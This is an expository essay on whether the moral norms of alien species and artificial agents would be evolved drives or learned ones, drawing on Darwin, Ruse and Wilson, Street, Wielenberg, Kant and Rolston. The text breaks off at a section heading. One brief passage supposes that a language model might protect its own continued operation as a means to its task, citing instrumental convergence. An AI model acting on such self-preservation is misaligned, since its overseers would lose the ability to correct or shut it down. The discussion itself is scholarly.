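# Evolved drives or transmitted norms: where the ethics of alien and artificial minds would come from

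## The question and the terms it needs

Moral philosophers, evolutionary theorists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers study where moral norms would come from in minds that do not share human ancestry, such as those of an intelligent alien species or an artificial agent. If such a being followed ethical norms, they might express drives that natural selection had fixed in its lineage, above all drives to survive and expand. Or they might be rules it had learned from others, which it would have held in a different form, or not at all, had it been taught differently. The answer affects what people should expect of an alien civilisation and how developers should give values to artificial agents.

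The dispute over human morality is old. The philosopher Jesse Prinz opens *Is Morality Innate?* with Francis Hutcheson, who wrote in 1725 that the "Author of Nature" had given people a moral sense to direct their actions. Charles Darwin offered a biological explanation instead in *The Descent of Man* (1871), tracing conscience to the social instincts of animals. He remarked that beings reared like hive-bees would think it a duty to kill their brothers. Prinz himself thinks people learn their morality.

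### Two accounts at full strength

An evolved drive is a standing motive that a lineage has because ancestors with it left more descendants. The drive account holds that such motives become norms in creatures that can put them into words. Many people believe, for example, that they owe more to their families than to strangers. William FitzPatrick, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, raises the possibility that this conviction comes at least in part from an evolved tendency to favour kin, like the tendencies of other animals. He suggests only a background influence on beliefs that culture also shapes. The strongest version of the account holds that selection settles what a species' norms are about, that culture supplies the wording and local detail, and that any species produced by selection will value its own survival in some form.

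A transmitted norm is a rule of conduct that a mind holds because it learned it from others, who also enforce it. Prinz defends this account for human morality. In *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response*, published in Philosophy Now, he argues that moral variation makes most sense if morality is based on neither reason nor observation, and notes that children begin to learn values before they can reason effectively. He does not deny that humans are helpful by nature, but in a passage that Rosas (2012) quotes, he calls biologically based behaviours "culturally malleable and insufficient to guide our behavior without cultural elaboration". He thinks culture turns these behaviours into norms by grounding them in moral emotions. Rosas agrees that a kindly disposition is not yet morality, but is less convinced that this counts against nativism, the view that morality is innate.

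Both sides can therefore accept that humans have evolved social dispositions, but they disagree about how much those dispositions determine people's codes of conduct. If a drive to help others is compatible with only two or three codes, most of the code is fixed before any teaching starts, but if it is compatible with a hundred, an observer who knows about the drive can infer little about the code.

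### Selection, with and without genes

Natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and leave different numbers of successors because of those traits. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions for it, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary:

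1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Fitness is heritable: the contributions that parents and their offspring make to future generations correlate.

While all three hold, the population evolves. Lewontin illustrates this with experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let an enzyme copy RNA molecules in a simple mixture. Copying mistakes produced mutants. With a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis present, the ordinary strain took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Over 41 minutes, the ordinary strain would double ten times and the mutant about twenty, so the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA would rise more than a thousandfold. Without the chemical, both strains doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. An evolved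 trait reflects what helped reproduction in a past environment, and it may not help in the present one.

The conditions require less than people often assume. They do not require scarcity. Lewontin points out that two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The conditions are also not limited to organisms. Male mice with one copy of certain gene variants pass them to more than the expected share of their offspring, although two copies kill or sterilise the animal, and a small population can die out if a sterilising variant takes over. So the claim that selection favours survival is incomplete unless it specifies whose survival. The conditions do not require genes either, and Lewontin says explicitly that the correlation between parent and offspring could come from cultural inheritance.

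Cultural evolution is change over time in what a population learns from its members, including change by selection among learned traits or among groups. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes learning from parents (vertical transmission), from other members of an earlier generation (oblique transmission), and from contemporaries (horizontal transmission). Human genes are transmitted only vertically. Horizontal transmission produces faster change because a new trait can spread within a single generation. People also choose whom to copy. Conformist transmission is a tendency to copy the majority more often than its share of the population would predict. For example, if 60 per cent of a village shares food and 75 per cent of newcomers take up sharing, the newcomers are conformists in this sense. Such conformity can keep neighbouring groups different.

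Researchers disagree about how far the parallel with genes goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reports that Lewontin himself, writing with Fracchia in 1999, denied that culture has any analogue of reproduction and natural selection. People choose and rework what they learn, and one belief may have many sources. Most researchers in the field now study how the frequencies of learned traits change, without assuming that culture comes in gene-like units. Either way, the two accounts of norms differ over whether a motive is inherited biologically or taught, not over whether selection took place, since learned rules can undergo selection too.

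### Sharing food with non-relatives

Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, call human cooperation with non-kin an anomaly in the animal kingdom. Chudek and Henrich, in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, include food sharing among its large-scale forms, in which people regularly cooperate even with strangers.

A defender of evolved drives would start with the uncertainty of hunting. Hunters may have more meat than their families can eat one day and none the next. They lose little by giving away the surplus, and the gift may keep them alive if the receiver later shares with them on a bad day. Ancestors who felt inclined to give, and who grew angry at people who only took, would have left more descendants than those who ate alone. On this view, the rule that one must share one's catch expresses an inclination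 people already had.

A defender of transmitted norms would start with how a child learns to share food. She watches adults divide a carcass, hears them mock a man who hid his portion, and is scolded when she hides hers. Later she scolds others for doing the same. Had she grown up among people who thought each household should eat what it catches, she would have learned that rule instead and enforced it with the same conviction.

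An infant moved from a village that shares to one that does not keeps her ancestry but gets a different upbringing. If sharing expresses a drive common to the species, she should feel some pull towards it wherever she grows up, and the second village should have to work to suppress it. If sharing is a transmitted norm, she should follow the second village's rule without feeling that anything is missing. In the reverse case, the sharing village raises a child whose forebears always fed alone, so the upbringing stays the same and the ancestry changes. On the drive account, this child will share only when others are watching, if at all. On the transmission account, she will share like everyone else, provided that she can learn rules and cares about being scolded.

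In practice, parents usually supply both the genes and the first lessons, so a norm that children learn from them can look just like an inherited drive, and it takes adoption, migration or learning from peers to distinguish the two. Variation between societies also does not prove that a norm is learned, because a drive might be conditional (share when catches are irregular) and so produce different conduct in different places without teaching. Chudek and Henrich cite ethnographic evidence that makes this explanation harder to defend: some groups cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others with the same ecology and technology cooperate only in house-building and rituals. Their circumstances may still differ in some way that ethnographers have missed.

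### Gene–culture coevolution

The proviso about minding a scolding points to a third position, gene–culture coevolution, in which genetic and cultural inheritance interact over long periods and each alters the conditions under which the other changes. Gintis (2011), in *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality*, explains why a species might need both kinds of inheritance. If food is always richest where it is warmest, an animal benefits from a built-in preference for warmth. If the best feeding temperature shifts within a lifetime, the animal does better to find it by trial and error. Some conditions fall between these extremes and persist imperfectly from one generation to the next. What the parents learned is then still useful to their offspring, and it can be passed on through culture but not through genes.

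The standard example is milk digestion. Most humans, like most mammals, lose the ability to digest lactose as they mature. The usual explanation for the exceptions, which Kasser, Lala and colleagues describe in *Not by selection alone*, is that the learned practice of dairy farming gave an advantage to adults with gene variants for digesting milk. The spread of those variants may then have made dairying more worthwhile. In *Gene-culture coevolution in the age of genomics*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010) discuss the hypothesis that cultural changes have often led to genetic ones in this way, because culture normally changes faster than genes.

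Gintis puts the general case in three equations. Let g stand for genetic variables, c for cultural ones and e for the environment:

dg/dt = F(g, c, e)
dc/dt = G(g, c, e)
de/dt = H(e)

Gintis uses them to argue against the view that culture is only an effect of genes, which a long-run theory could leave out. That would require eliminating c from the equation for genetic change. He argues that this works only if F does not depend on c, but in the milk case it does. The argument requires that culture depend partly on its own past. If customs always quickly became whatever genes and surroundings determined, c would be a function of g and e, and one could substitute it away. Gintis therefore makes the result depend on high-fidelity transmission over many generations.

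Applied to morality, the idea is that humans have evolved to learn norms. Chudek and Henrich propose a "norm-psychology", evolved mechanisms for working out the standards of one's community, following them and punishing people who break them. Gintis suggests that this readiness to learn and follow norms could have spread because, where children need years to acquire skills with no immediate payoff, those who respond to their teachers' rewards and sanctions will outbreed those who do not. The two accounts are therefore compatible in humans, since the readiness is an evolved drive and the particular rule is a transmitted norm. The infant who moves between villages adopts the second village's rule, while the child of solitary feeders may adopt neither village's rule because she lacks the readiness.

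It also puts few limits on what norms can require. Chudek and Henrich stress that reputation and punishment can sustain almost any costly rule once it is common, including rules about food, clothing and sharing. To explain why cooperative rules became widespread, they add cultural group selection. Norms spread this way when the groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or when other groups copy the norms. Researchers still dispute how much of human cooperation this explains, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

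The evidence for coevolution is also stronger for digestion than for morals. Kasser and colleagues acknowledge that many see coevolution as confined to a few examples such as milk digestion. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the claim that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for norms. In her view, genes supply general processes that serve many purposes in many species, and culture supplies the parts specific to norms. If she is right, people learn some of their readiness for norms too, and a mind with quite different ancestry might acquire it.

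### Cause, content and correctness

People discussing alien or artificial ethics often confuse what causes a mind to hold a norm, what the norm requires, and whether the norm is correct. The cause of a norm does not determine its content, since selection can produce tenderness towards offspring and teaching can produce a duty to conquer one's neighbours. It is therefore a mistake to infer that evolved norms would be ruthless or learned ones benign.

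Whether a norm is correct is a separate question from where it came from. FitzPatrick observes, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, that investigating the causes of people's moral beliefs involves no normative commitment. Suppose biologists established that a species values expansion because its expansive ancestors outbred the rest. They would have explained the norm without showing whether expansion is good or bad. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes are, could accept the explanation and still ask whether the species is mistaken. Some philosophers argue that such a history is a reason to distrust the resulting beliefs, but they need a further premise about how selection relates to moral truth.

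### Alien species and language models

A technological alien species would very probably have both an evolutionary and a cultural history. Selection is the accepted explanation of how complex organisms arise without a designer. No individual could invent radio from nothing, so members of such a species would have to build on what others had already discovered. But they would not necessarily enforce norms on one another as humans do. We can at least conceive of a species whose young learn techniques from their elders without caring about their elders' approval.

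Artificial agents have a different history. The main example at present is the language model, an AI system that developers train to predict text and usually train further to act as an assistant or agent. In the first stage, pretraining, software splits a very large body of text, most of it by human writers, into short pieces called tokens. The model is a network with a great many adjustable numbers, and at each point in the text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. A model with only this training can continue a sermon or a villain's speech, but it has little consistent behaviour of its own. Developers shape its behaviour in the later stages, called post-training. They train it on sample answers of the kind they want, adjust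 it towards answers that people or other models rate more highly, and reward it for completing tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that has to run.

Training adjusts a single network, whereas Lewontin's conditions for natural selection require a population with parents and offspring. Something closer to selection occurs among whole models, since developers abandon some and build on others, but people control which models have successors, as breeders do in domestication. A language model is not a standard case of culture either, because it learns mostly from humans. Richerson and Boyd's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as typical, limits culture to information that individuals acquire from members of their own species.

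Human text is also full of ambition and the fear of death. A model that writes about wanting to go on existing may have learned this from human authors whose wish to live evolved. In that case, an evolved human motive has reached the model by transmission. Or the model may have neither inherited nor learned such a wish, and may protect itself because staying in operation helps with its task. Proponents of instrumental convergence expect this because they claim that agents with very different final goals would all seek survival and resources as means to those goals.

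### What the evidence can reach

Nobody has observed an alien mind, so every conclusion about one extrapolates from life on Earth or from machines that humans built. A thought experiment that describes a coherent, intelligent mind without a particular norm can show that the norm does not follow from intelligence alone, but it cannot show how common such minds are. Arguments from selection give reasons to expect certain traits in lineages that survive for a long time. They do not settle whether those traits are motives of individuals or policies of their institutions. Researchers can use a formal model to work out exactly what follows from a set of assumptions, but they then have to find out whether any real population meets them.

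Researchers who observe human societies and social animals study actual conduct, but ancestry and upbringing usually vary together in their cases. All known life also shares a common descent, so even distant species are not fully independent trials. Experimenters who breed animals or evolve programs control the ancestry, but they also choose what counts as success. Groups of language models let researchers watch conventions form repeatedly among agents without evolved drives of their own, but those agents have already learned about conventions from human writing. With a single model, researchers can change one stage of training, rerun it and compare the resulting values, which nobody can do with a species. Such tests bear directly on artificial agents, but for aliens they can show at most what a mind may learn without an evolutionary history.

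## Thought experiments about differently evolved moral beings

### Darwin's hive-bees

Nobody can yet study an alien morality, so philosophers and biologists have imagined species with other evolutionary histories and asked what those species would think right. The best-known example is in *The Descent of Man*, where Darwin imagines humans raised under the same conditions as hive-bees. He thought that unmarried women would then consider it a duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees kill the drones, that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering.

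Darwin argued that any animal with well-marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as a human's. In his view, social instincts such as sympathy are always present, whereas hunger or anger is strong for a while and then passes. An animal that could remember and compare its motives would often realize that it had neglected a lasting instinct to satisfy a passing one, and it would be miserable. His example is swallows, which sometimes leave their young to die in the nest because the urge to migrate overpowers the parental instinct. After migrating, a swallow with a human memory would be unable to stop picturing its young dying of cold and hunger. Once such animals could speak, the community's opinion of how each member should act would become their main guide, and habit would strengthen their obedience to it.

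In his bee example, Darwin kept social instincts and a human level of intellect fixed and varied what the instincts prompt the animal to do. He concluded that intelligent bees would have a conscience, but would feel obliged to do things humans abhor. He compared this to the sense of beauty, which various animals seem to have in some form, though they admire very different objects.

Darwin's example changes ancestry and upbringing together. He describes the people in it as "reared" like hive-bees, which might suggest that upbringing alone would produce the duty to kill, but elsewhere in the chapter he attributes the workers' hatred of their brothers to natural selection, because it served the community. We therefore cannot learn from the example what a human child raised by bees would think, or what an intelligent bee raised in a human family would think of its brothers.

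Darwin also gave teaching a large role in human morality. He repeats a magistrate's story about a man in Western Australia who believed he had to kill a woman of a distant tribe because his wife had died. The magistrate forbade it, and the man grew thin and could not rest or eat. He later disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health, and his other wife said he had carried out the killing. Darwin took the story to show that breaking a rule sacred to one's tribe can cause the deepest distress, even when the rule is not based on any particular social instinct. He added that a belief that adults constantly impress on young children seems to acquire "almost the nature of an instinct". A visitor to the hive could not tell from the strength of the workers' conviction whether they had inherited it or learned it.

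Two of Darwin's contemporaries objected to the example. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for making the brutal behaviour of bees moral. Darwin replied that she had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution" to the problem of population. Darwin answered that humans had often dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls, so he doubted that the superior bee's solution would be milder.

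His answer to Sidgwick is the weaker of the two. It shows that intelligence does not guarantee mildness, but Darwin believed that reason leads people to extend their sympathy from the tribe to the nation, then to all nations, and eventually to other animals. He says that social instincts, with the help of an active intellect and habit, "naturally lead to the golden rule". If that holds for any social animal, intelligent bees might in time come to doubt that they should kill the drones. Or they might adopt the golden rule and still kill them, if each worker sincerely wished to be killed once she was no longer useful to the hive.

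### Epigenetic rules

In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson draw a more sweeping conclusion from the same idea. They argue that human moral premises result from "an idiosyncratic genetic history", and they see no evidence that any such premises are "global optima", meaning premises that would favour the survival of any civilised species, whatever its form or planet. Forecasts that old civilisations would all come to value survival and expansion depend on the existence of something close to such an optimum.

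Their explanation relies on what they call epigenetic rules, which are genetically based processes of development that predispose an individual to adopt one or a few forms of behaviour rather than others. The clearest example is colour vision, which is not a moral case. Light changes continuously in wavelength from purple to red, but people see four basic colours with narrow, ambiguous bands between them. When speakers of twenty languages placed their colour words on a chart, the words fell into four clusters. In another experiment, volunteers among the Dani of New Guinea, who had very few colour words, learned invented ones. Those whose new words matched the four clusters learned about twice as fast as those whose words fell between them. The Dani could learn either vocabulary, but over many generations such a difference in ease of learning could influence which vocabularies a culture ends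 up with.

Ruse and Wilson's moral example is brother-sister incest. Children who live closely together before the age of about six are usually unable to form strong sexual bonds with each other later. Researchers found this even among unrelated children whom adults encouraged to marry, both in Israeli kibbutzim and in Chinese households that raised a son's future wife alongside him. Ruse and Wilson infer that selection produced the inhibition because inbreeding harms offspring, and that taboos then reinforced it. They offer this as the general pattern for morality, in which genes bias development, people choose among the options their culture makes available, and agreement and religious sanction then harden the choice into a code.

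Wilson had also modelled this process with Charles Lumsden. If individuals have a strong bias against sibling incest and care little about other people's preferences, the model predicts that nearly all societies will reject it almost completely. With a weaker bias, the typical society moves towards the middle of the scale between rejection and acceptance. If individuals respond much more to what others prefer, the distribution of societies splits into two peaks, even though nobody's genes differ. Ruse and Wilson call such models crude, and present the incest case as support for the influence of genes. But the model implies that a species of strong conformists could have the same inherited bias everywhere and still develop opposed codes. To predict an alien morality from it, one would need to know how strong the aliens' biases were and how much they copied one another.

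Ruse and Wilson think it easy to conceive of an intelligent species that regards cannibalism, incest, parricide and eating one another's faeces as highly moral. Many animals do some or all of these things. They conclude that the ethical code of one species "cannot be translated into that of another". This does not follow, because two codes can differ in what they require and still be intelligible to each other's followers. Ruse and Wilson themselves explain the imagined code in English, as a set of practices that helped the aliens' ancestors to survive.

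They also conclude that no objective morality exists. They argue that external moral truths are redundant if people would think about right and wrong exactly as they do without them. *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (Ruse, 2009) opens with the pair's earlier slogan that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection". Redundancy gives us a reason to stop citing moral truths when we explain people's beliefs, but it does not prove that there are none.

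### The blank-slate species

Ruse and Wilson also imagine the opposite case, a species whose moral code comes entirely from accidents of history. Its members have evolved something like an all-purpose computer instead of a biased brain. Some of them made up rules long ago, and those whose rules produced an ideal level of cooperation survived. This is a pure transmission account. Ruse and Wilson object that a brain equally open to "killing is wrong" and "killing is right" would itself need an exact genetic prescription, with elaborate machinery to keep it balanced. It might need a skull many times the size of a human one, and a slight deviation would make it biased again. They conclude that there is "no escape from the biological foundation of mind".

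Even if all of this were true, it would show only that genes build the capacity to learn norms, which a defender of transmitted norms can accept. Someone who knew everything about the genes still couldn't say whether the species forbids killing.

The objection also depends on the word "perfect". An ordinary coin is very nearly fair without any machinery to keep it so, although no mint could make one exactly fair. Likewise, a brain might have slight leanings that a few years of teaching would easily reverse, and a defender of transmission needs no more than that. Ruse and Wilson give no calculation to show that rough openness would burden an organism. Their better argument is the evidence that human brains are not even roughly open.

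The objection in its original form fails for a mind not built by genes. Developers usually begin training a language model with its adjustable numbers set at random. The network then has no moral preference between "killing is wrong" and "killing is right". It is open to either because it contains no information about killing, not because some mechanism balances the two sentences.

Such a network does not understand either sentence, whereas Ruse and Wilson imagined a creature that already thinks and has moral sensitivity. By the time a model can discuss killing, it has learned from a great deal of human writing in which people mostly condemn killing. So their suspicion of blank slates is partly right. A mind may be unable to learn what moral words mean without also picking up some of the attitudes of the people who use them. Any learner must also favour some generalisations over others, or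 it could not go beyond the examples it has seen. But in an artificial network, these biases come from teachers and engineers. In an animal, selection has removed most of the biases that would have prevented its ancestors from reproducing, so we have some idea of the direction of those that remain. We have no such guide to the initial biases of an artificial network, because they did not spread through reproduction.

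### Street's dilemma

Ruse and Wilson moved quickly from the origin of moral beliefs to the claim that nothing makes them true. The philosopher Sharon Street supplies a more careful argument about the same step. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, is arguing against the view that some facts about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Moral realism, in the sense used here, is one form of that view. Her argument runs as follows:

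1. Natural selection has had a very large influence on what humans value.
2. A realist must either deny or assert that this influence is related to the independent truths about value.
3. If the realist denies it, human values could match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence, and most of our evaluative judgements are probably wrong.
4. If the realist asserts it, the realist must say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and biology has a better explanation.
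5. Realism therefore cannot account for the influence of selection on human values.

In the first step of her argument, Street imagines that humans had evolved more like other animals. If they had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that circumstances demanded killing offspring that were not their own, and females would not hold it against them and would soon accept them as mates. If they had evolved more like bonobos, they would feel that all kinds of situations called for sex with all kinds of partners. If they had evolved more like social insects, they might care overwhelmingly about the community and regard their own survival as good only when it was useful to others. Street argues that in each case people's considered moral judgements would also have been different, in ways that loosely corresponded to these feelings.

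She says "loosely" because she does not think people inherit moral judgements themselves. Whether someone believes that one ought to return favours probably depends mostly on culture and upbringing. She thinks selection directly shaped older, simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's apparent feeling that help calls for help in return. She also thinks it probably favoured flexibility above all, with strong predispositions only on core matters like survival, offspring and reciprocity. Her premise is therefore compatible with much cultural transmission. She warns that her evolutionary claims are speculative and that her conclusions depend on them.

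Street argues that if a realist takes the option in the third step, human values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda and drifts with the wind and tides. It could arrive only by luck. A realist might reply that people can steer by reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street answers that reflection always means testing some evaluative judgements against others, so if the whole collection is unreliable, the judgements that people use as tests are unreliable too.

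Street questions the option in the fourth step. It looks better at first because knowing the truth usually helps an animal, but she asks how knowing this particular kind of truth would have helped. An animal that misses an irreducible fact about value suffers nothing comparable to being eaten by a predator it failed to notice. Ancestors who felt that they should care for their offspring left more offspring simply because they cared for them. Street calls this the adaptive link account, because the judgement links a circumstance to a useful response, which helps whether or not the judgement is true. The account also easily explains people's deep tendency to favour their own group over outsiders as a product of selection. Few realists would want to explain that tendency by saying that outsiders really do matter less.

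A realist might instead say that moral knowledge is a by-product of some other ability. People can do astrophysics, though nobody thinks that selection favoured ancestors who were good at it. Street replies that astrophysics extends simpler abilities to discover and model the physical world, which did help our ancestors. The realist must give a similar account of the simpler ability behind moral knowledge. If that ability had nothing to do with moral truth, she says, it would be as surprising for it to yield moral knowledge as for a fully developed eye to appear by accident. Her reply is persuasive if detecting moral truths requires a special sense, but less so if general reasoning is enough, as it may be in mathematics and as Kantians think it is in ethics.

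Street concludes that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. On one version of this view, which she uses as an illustration, a person has a reason to do something if her judgement that she has that reason would survive careful reflection in light of her other values. A lion-like species whose approval of infanticide survived its own reflection would then not be mistaken. A realist could say that the whole species was wrong, but would have to explain why humans were luckier in the values they evolved.

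### A mind formed by culture

Street says that one could construct the same dilemma for any causal influence on values, not just evolution, that meets two conditions. The influence must be extensive enough to lead to scepticism if it is distorting, and some scientific explanation of the values must be better than saying that people tracked the truth.

A being might have no inherited moral leanings and acquire all its norms from the community that raised it. Culture would then account for everything it values, so the condition on extent would hold. Whether the other condition holds depends on why the norms spread. If they spread because newcomers copied the majority, because the community punished dissent, or because groups with those norms outlasted others, then moral truth plays no part in the explanation, and the being would face the same dilemma as Street's humans.

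But realists can appeal to culture in a way they can't appeal to genes, because communities can change their norms by argument. When a child learns from a teacher that the Earth goes round the Sun, the belief is no less sound for being passed on, because the astronomers who first taught it had evidence. A realist could say that moral teaching works in the same way when it begins with people who reasoned well. Street would ask what those first reasoners were responding to, and whether they did more than test some of their values against others. The dilemma therefore still applies to the source of what was taught.

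An artificial mind that learned its values from human writing would therefore inherit the human version of the problem. If it agreed with us that parents have special duties to their children, its agreement would not independently confirm the view, because it would have learned the view from people shaped by natural selection. Agreement from an alien species with a very different history would be stronger evidence that the view is correct, unless the aliens had also evolved to raise children who needed them. In that case, the adaptive link account would explain the agreement.

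### Is a different morality conceivable?

All of these cases assume that a radically different morality is possible, which the historian of science Robert Richards denies. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, he agrees with Darwin that human morality comes from an evolved capacity, but holds that moral judgements are objective and universally binding, and that we cannot coherently conceive of our own moral system, or that of an alien species, as fundamentally different from the one we have.

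Richards's earlier defence of evolutionary ethics (1986) could support this. He argues that humans have evolved to reason by practical rules as well as logical ones. A logical rule such as modus ponens takes us from "if it rains, the road gets wet" and "it is raining" to "the road is getting wet". A moral rule takes us from "this act enhances the community good" to "I ought to do it". If concern for the community good is part of what makes reasoning moral, then aliens who reasoned from quite different starting points would have some other system for guiding conduct, not an alien morality.

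Darwin's bees fit this rule rather well, since the workers kill their brothers for the good of the hive, as Darwin said in reply to Cobbe. Richards could say that the bees have the same moral system as humans and apply it in different circumstances. He may be right if "fundamentally different" refers only to the most abstract rule. But the claim is then less informative about aliens than it sounds, because two species could agree that one ought to serve the community and disagree about who belongs to it, what is good for it and whether its weaker members may live.

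The comparison to logic also has a problem. Modus ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the history of the creature using it, but the rule about the community good has no such guarantee. A lion-like species might find it just as natural to pass from "these cubs are not mine" to "I ought to kill them". To exclude that species, Richards needs to show that the human rule is correct or that no other could count as moral, and the fact that humans evolved to use the rule doesn't show either.

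### Long childhoods and shared care

The philosopher Erik Wielenberg, a realist who does not believe that morality requires a god, makes a more biological reply to Street. He doubts that her animals could ever have become moral beings. Rick Searle's essay *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* (2015) quotes and discusses the argument from Wielenberg's book *Robust Ethics*. As Searle explains it, humans can perceive moral truths because of their unusually long childhood. Children who need many years of care need parents who stay together and other adults who help raise them. Lions and bonobos lack the nuclear family, so Wielenberg suggests that a moralising species like ours needs an evolutionary path "significantly different from that of lions or bonobos". He adds that social insects are so different from us that it is hard to evaluate whether the laws of nature would permit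 a moralising version of them.

If this is right, it somewhat weakens Street's examples, which she uses to suggest that selection could have led moral beings to quite different values. Moral beings may resemble one another more than she supposes if moral thought develops only in beings with long childhoods and shared care. The reply also gives teaching a role in the evolution of morality, because a long childhood gives adults time to pass on norms.

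Searle hoped that Wielenberg would succeed, but objects that his reply makes moral knowledge parochial. If perceiving moral truth depends on pair bonds and shared childcare, humans might be the only species in the universe that can do it. Searle thinks this conflicts with the Copernican principle, the assumption that humans have no special place in the cosmos. He considers the answer that any intelligent species would need a long period of learning, but doubts it. Some biological species might pass knowledge directly from parent to offspring, and an artificial intelligence could share what it had learned with fully grown copies of itself, which would have no childhood.

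The charge of parochialism does not refute Wielenberg. Calculus would still be true if humans were the only species that understood it. But he must explain why the conditions that made humans moral beings also led them to the right answers. Long childhoods explain why humans care about children and the people who help raise them, but not why it is true that one ought to care about them. Without that explanation, Street can raise the same dilemma again. Wielenberg's evidence is also thin. Lions and bonobos lack both human families and human morality, but this does not show that human morality requires human families. Darwin thought that any animal with well-marked social instincts and enough intelligence would develop a moral sense.

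### Promises among rational beings

Another argument for shared norms does not depend on family life or any other part of a species' biology. In *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism*, the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston asks how Earthbound our ethics is. He suggests that asking extraterrestrials whether one should tell the truth, keep promises or be just might be more revealing than asking them about the value of pi or the atomic number of carbon. In his view, the golden rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity.

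Immanuel Kant had given a reason to expect this. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he will not. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the man could not get his loan. His plan works only while others do not do the same, so he cannot consistently want everyone to adopt it. Kant does not mention human bodies, families or feelings in this argument, and he held that the moral law binds all rational beings.

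If Kant is right, a being could work out norms by reasoning, so they need not come from evolved drives or teaching. Street would answer that the reasoning needs an evaluative starting point. The dishonest borrower may see that his plan depends on other people's honesty and still not care. A Kantian replies that he is then irrational, whatever his species. They disagree about whether reason alone can require anything of a creature that does not already value consistency in its conduct, and describing an alien cannot settle that disagreement.

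Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open how honest other beings would be in practice. A rule can bind a being that does not follow it, so a Kantian can hold that lying is wrong everywhere and still expect some beings to lie. The argument also matters most for beings who have different aims and must rely on one another's word. Members of Street's insect-like species, who want only what is good for the community, might rarely be tempted to break a promise. And although Kant's rule covers every rational being, actual norms of honesty often apply only within a group. Darwin noted that people who prize truthfulness among themselves have rarely thought it a sin to lie to an enemy. A civilisation could satisfy Rolston's test among its own members and still deceive outsiders.

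The golden rule allows even more variation, since it tells people to treat others as they themselves would want to be treated. Beings who wanted their relatives to eat them after death could follow it by eating their dead relatives.

There is also a less ambitious reason to expect norms of honesty elsewhere. No civilisation could develop advanced technology if its members could never trust one another's measurements. Selection among individuals or groups might then favour truthfulness in any such species, even if none of its members reasoned as Kant did. An observer who found that aliens kept their promises would not know whether selection or Kantian reasoning explained it.

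### The limits of imagined species

If the idea of Darwin's intelligent bees is coherent, intelligence and sociability together do not guarantee that a species will condemn killing brothers. But people can easily believe they have imagined something coherent when they have not.

Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, an essay on the moral uses of fictional aliens, describes two limits of imagination. First, people may be unable to imagine everything that is possible, as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suspected when he called the universe perhaps "queerer than we *can* suppose". This counts against Richards, since our failure to conceive of a different morality may just reflect our own limits. Second, people imagine things that could not exist or would not work. Kracher illustrates this with the architect Adolf Loos's story of a professor who proudly shows a saddler his saddle design.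 The saddler answers that he would have just as much imagination if he knew as little about horses, riding and leather as the professor.

Kracher also repeats the philosopher Mary Midgley's complaint that philosophers tend to say they can imagine a tribe which does this or that "without going to the trouble of actually doing it". Ruse and Wilson's aliens are a good example, because they are described in a single sentence, as practising parricide among other things. A civilisation has to preserve what its older members know, so the young would have to learn everything useful from their parents before killing them, or learn it from somebody else. Perhaps a species could live like that, but to find out, one would have to work through how it raised its young, who taught them and what stopped the killing from starting too early.

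Kracher also observes that imagined aliens tend to reflect the philosophy of whoever invented them. Ruse and Wilson thought that morality was an accident of ancestry, and their aliens are repugnant. Rolston, who thinks that ethics may extend beyond the Earth, suggests that extraterrestrials might keep promises. Darwin's case is more reliable because worker bees do kill drones, so he had to imagine only the intellect. Even so, nobody knows whether a lineage that lived like bees could acquire a human intellect and keep its instincts unchanged.

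Ruse and Wilson proposed a "comparative ethics", the study of conceivable moral systems that might evolve in other intelligent species. They hoped it would show which features of morality can vary and where humans stand among the possibilities. It could list possible codes, but how common each would be depends on how strong inherited leanings usually are and how easily teaching overcomes them. Darwin, Ruse and Wilson, and Street all vary the ancestry of their imagined beings and let the upbringing follow from it. Researchers cannot observe imagined beings under different upbringings, but human children with much the same genes grow up under very different codes, and researchers can look for rules common to all those codes.

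## Arguments that old civilisations would value survival and expansion

Ruse and Wilson saw no evidence that any moral premise would help every civilised species to survive. Other writers think that, given enough time, selection would give civilisations similar values wherever they began. They ask which kinds of being would still exist after a million years and which would have died out or become rare, rather than imagining a particular species.

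### Early ecology or later selection

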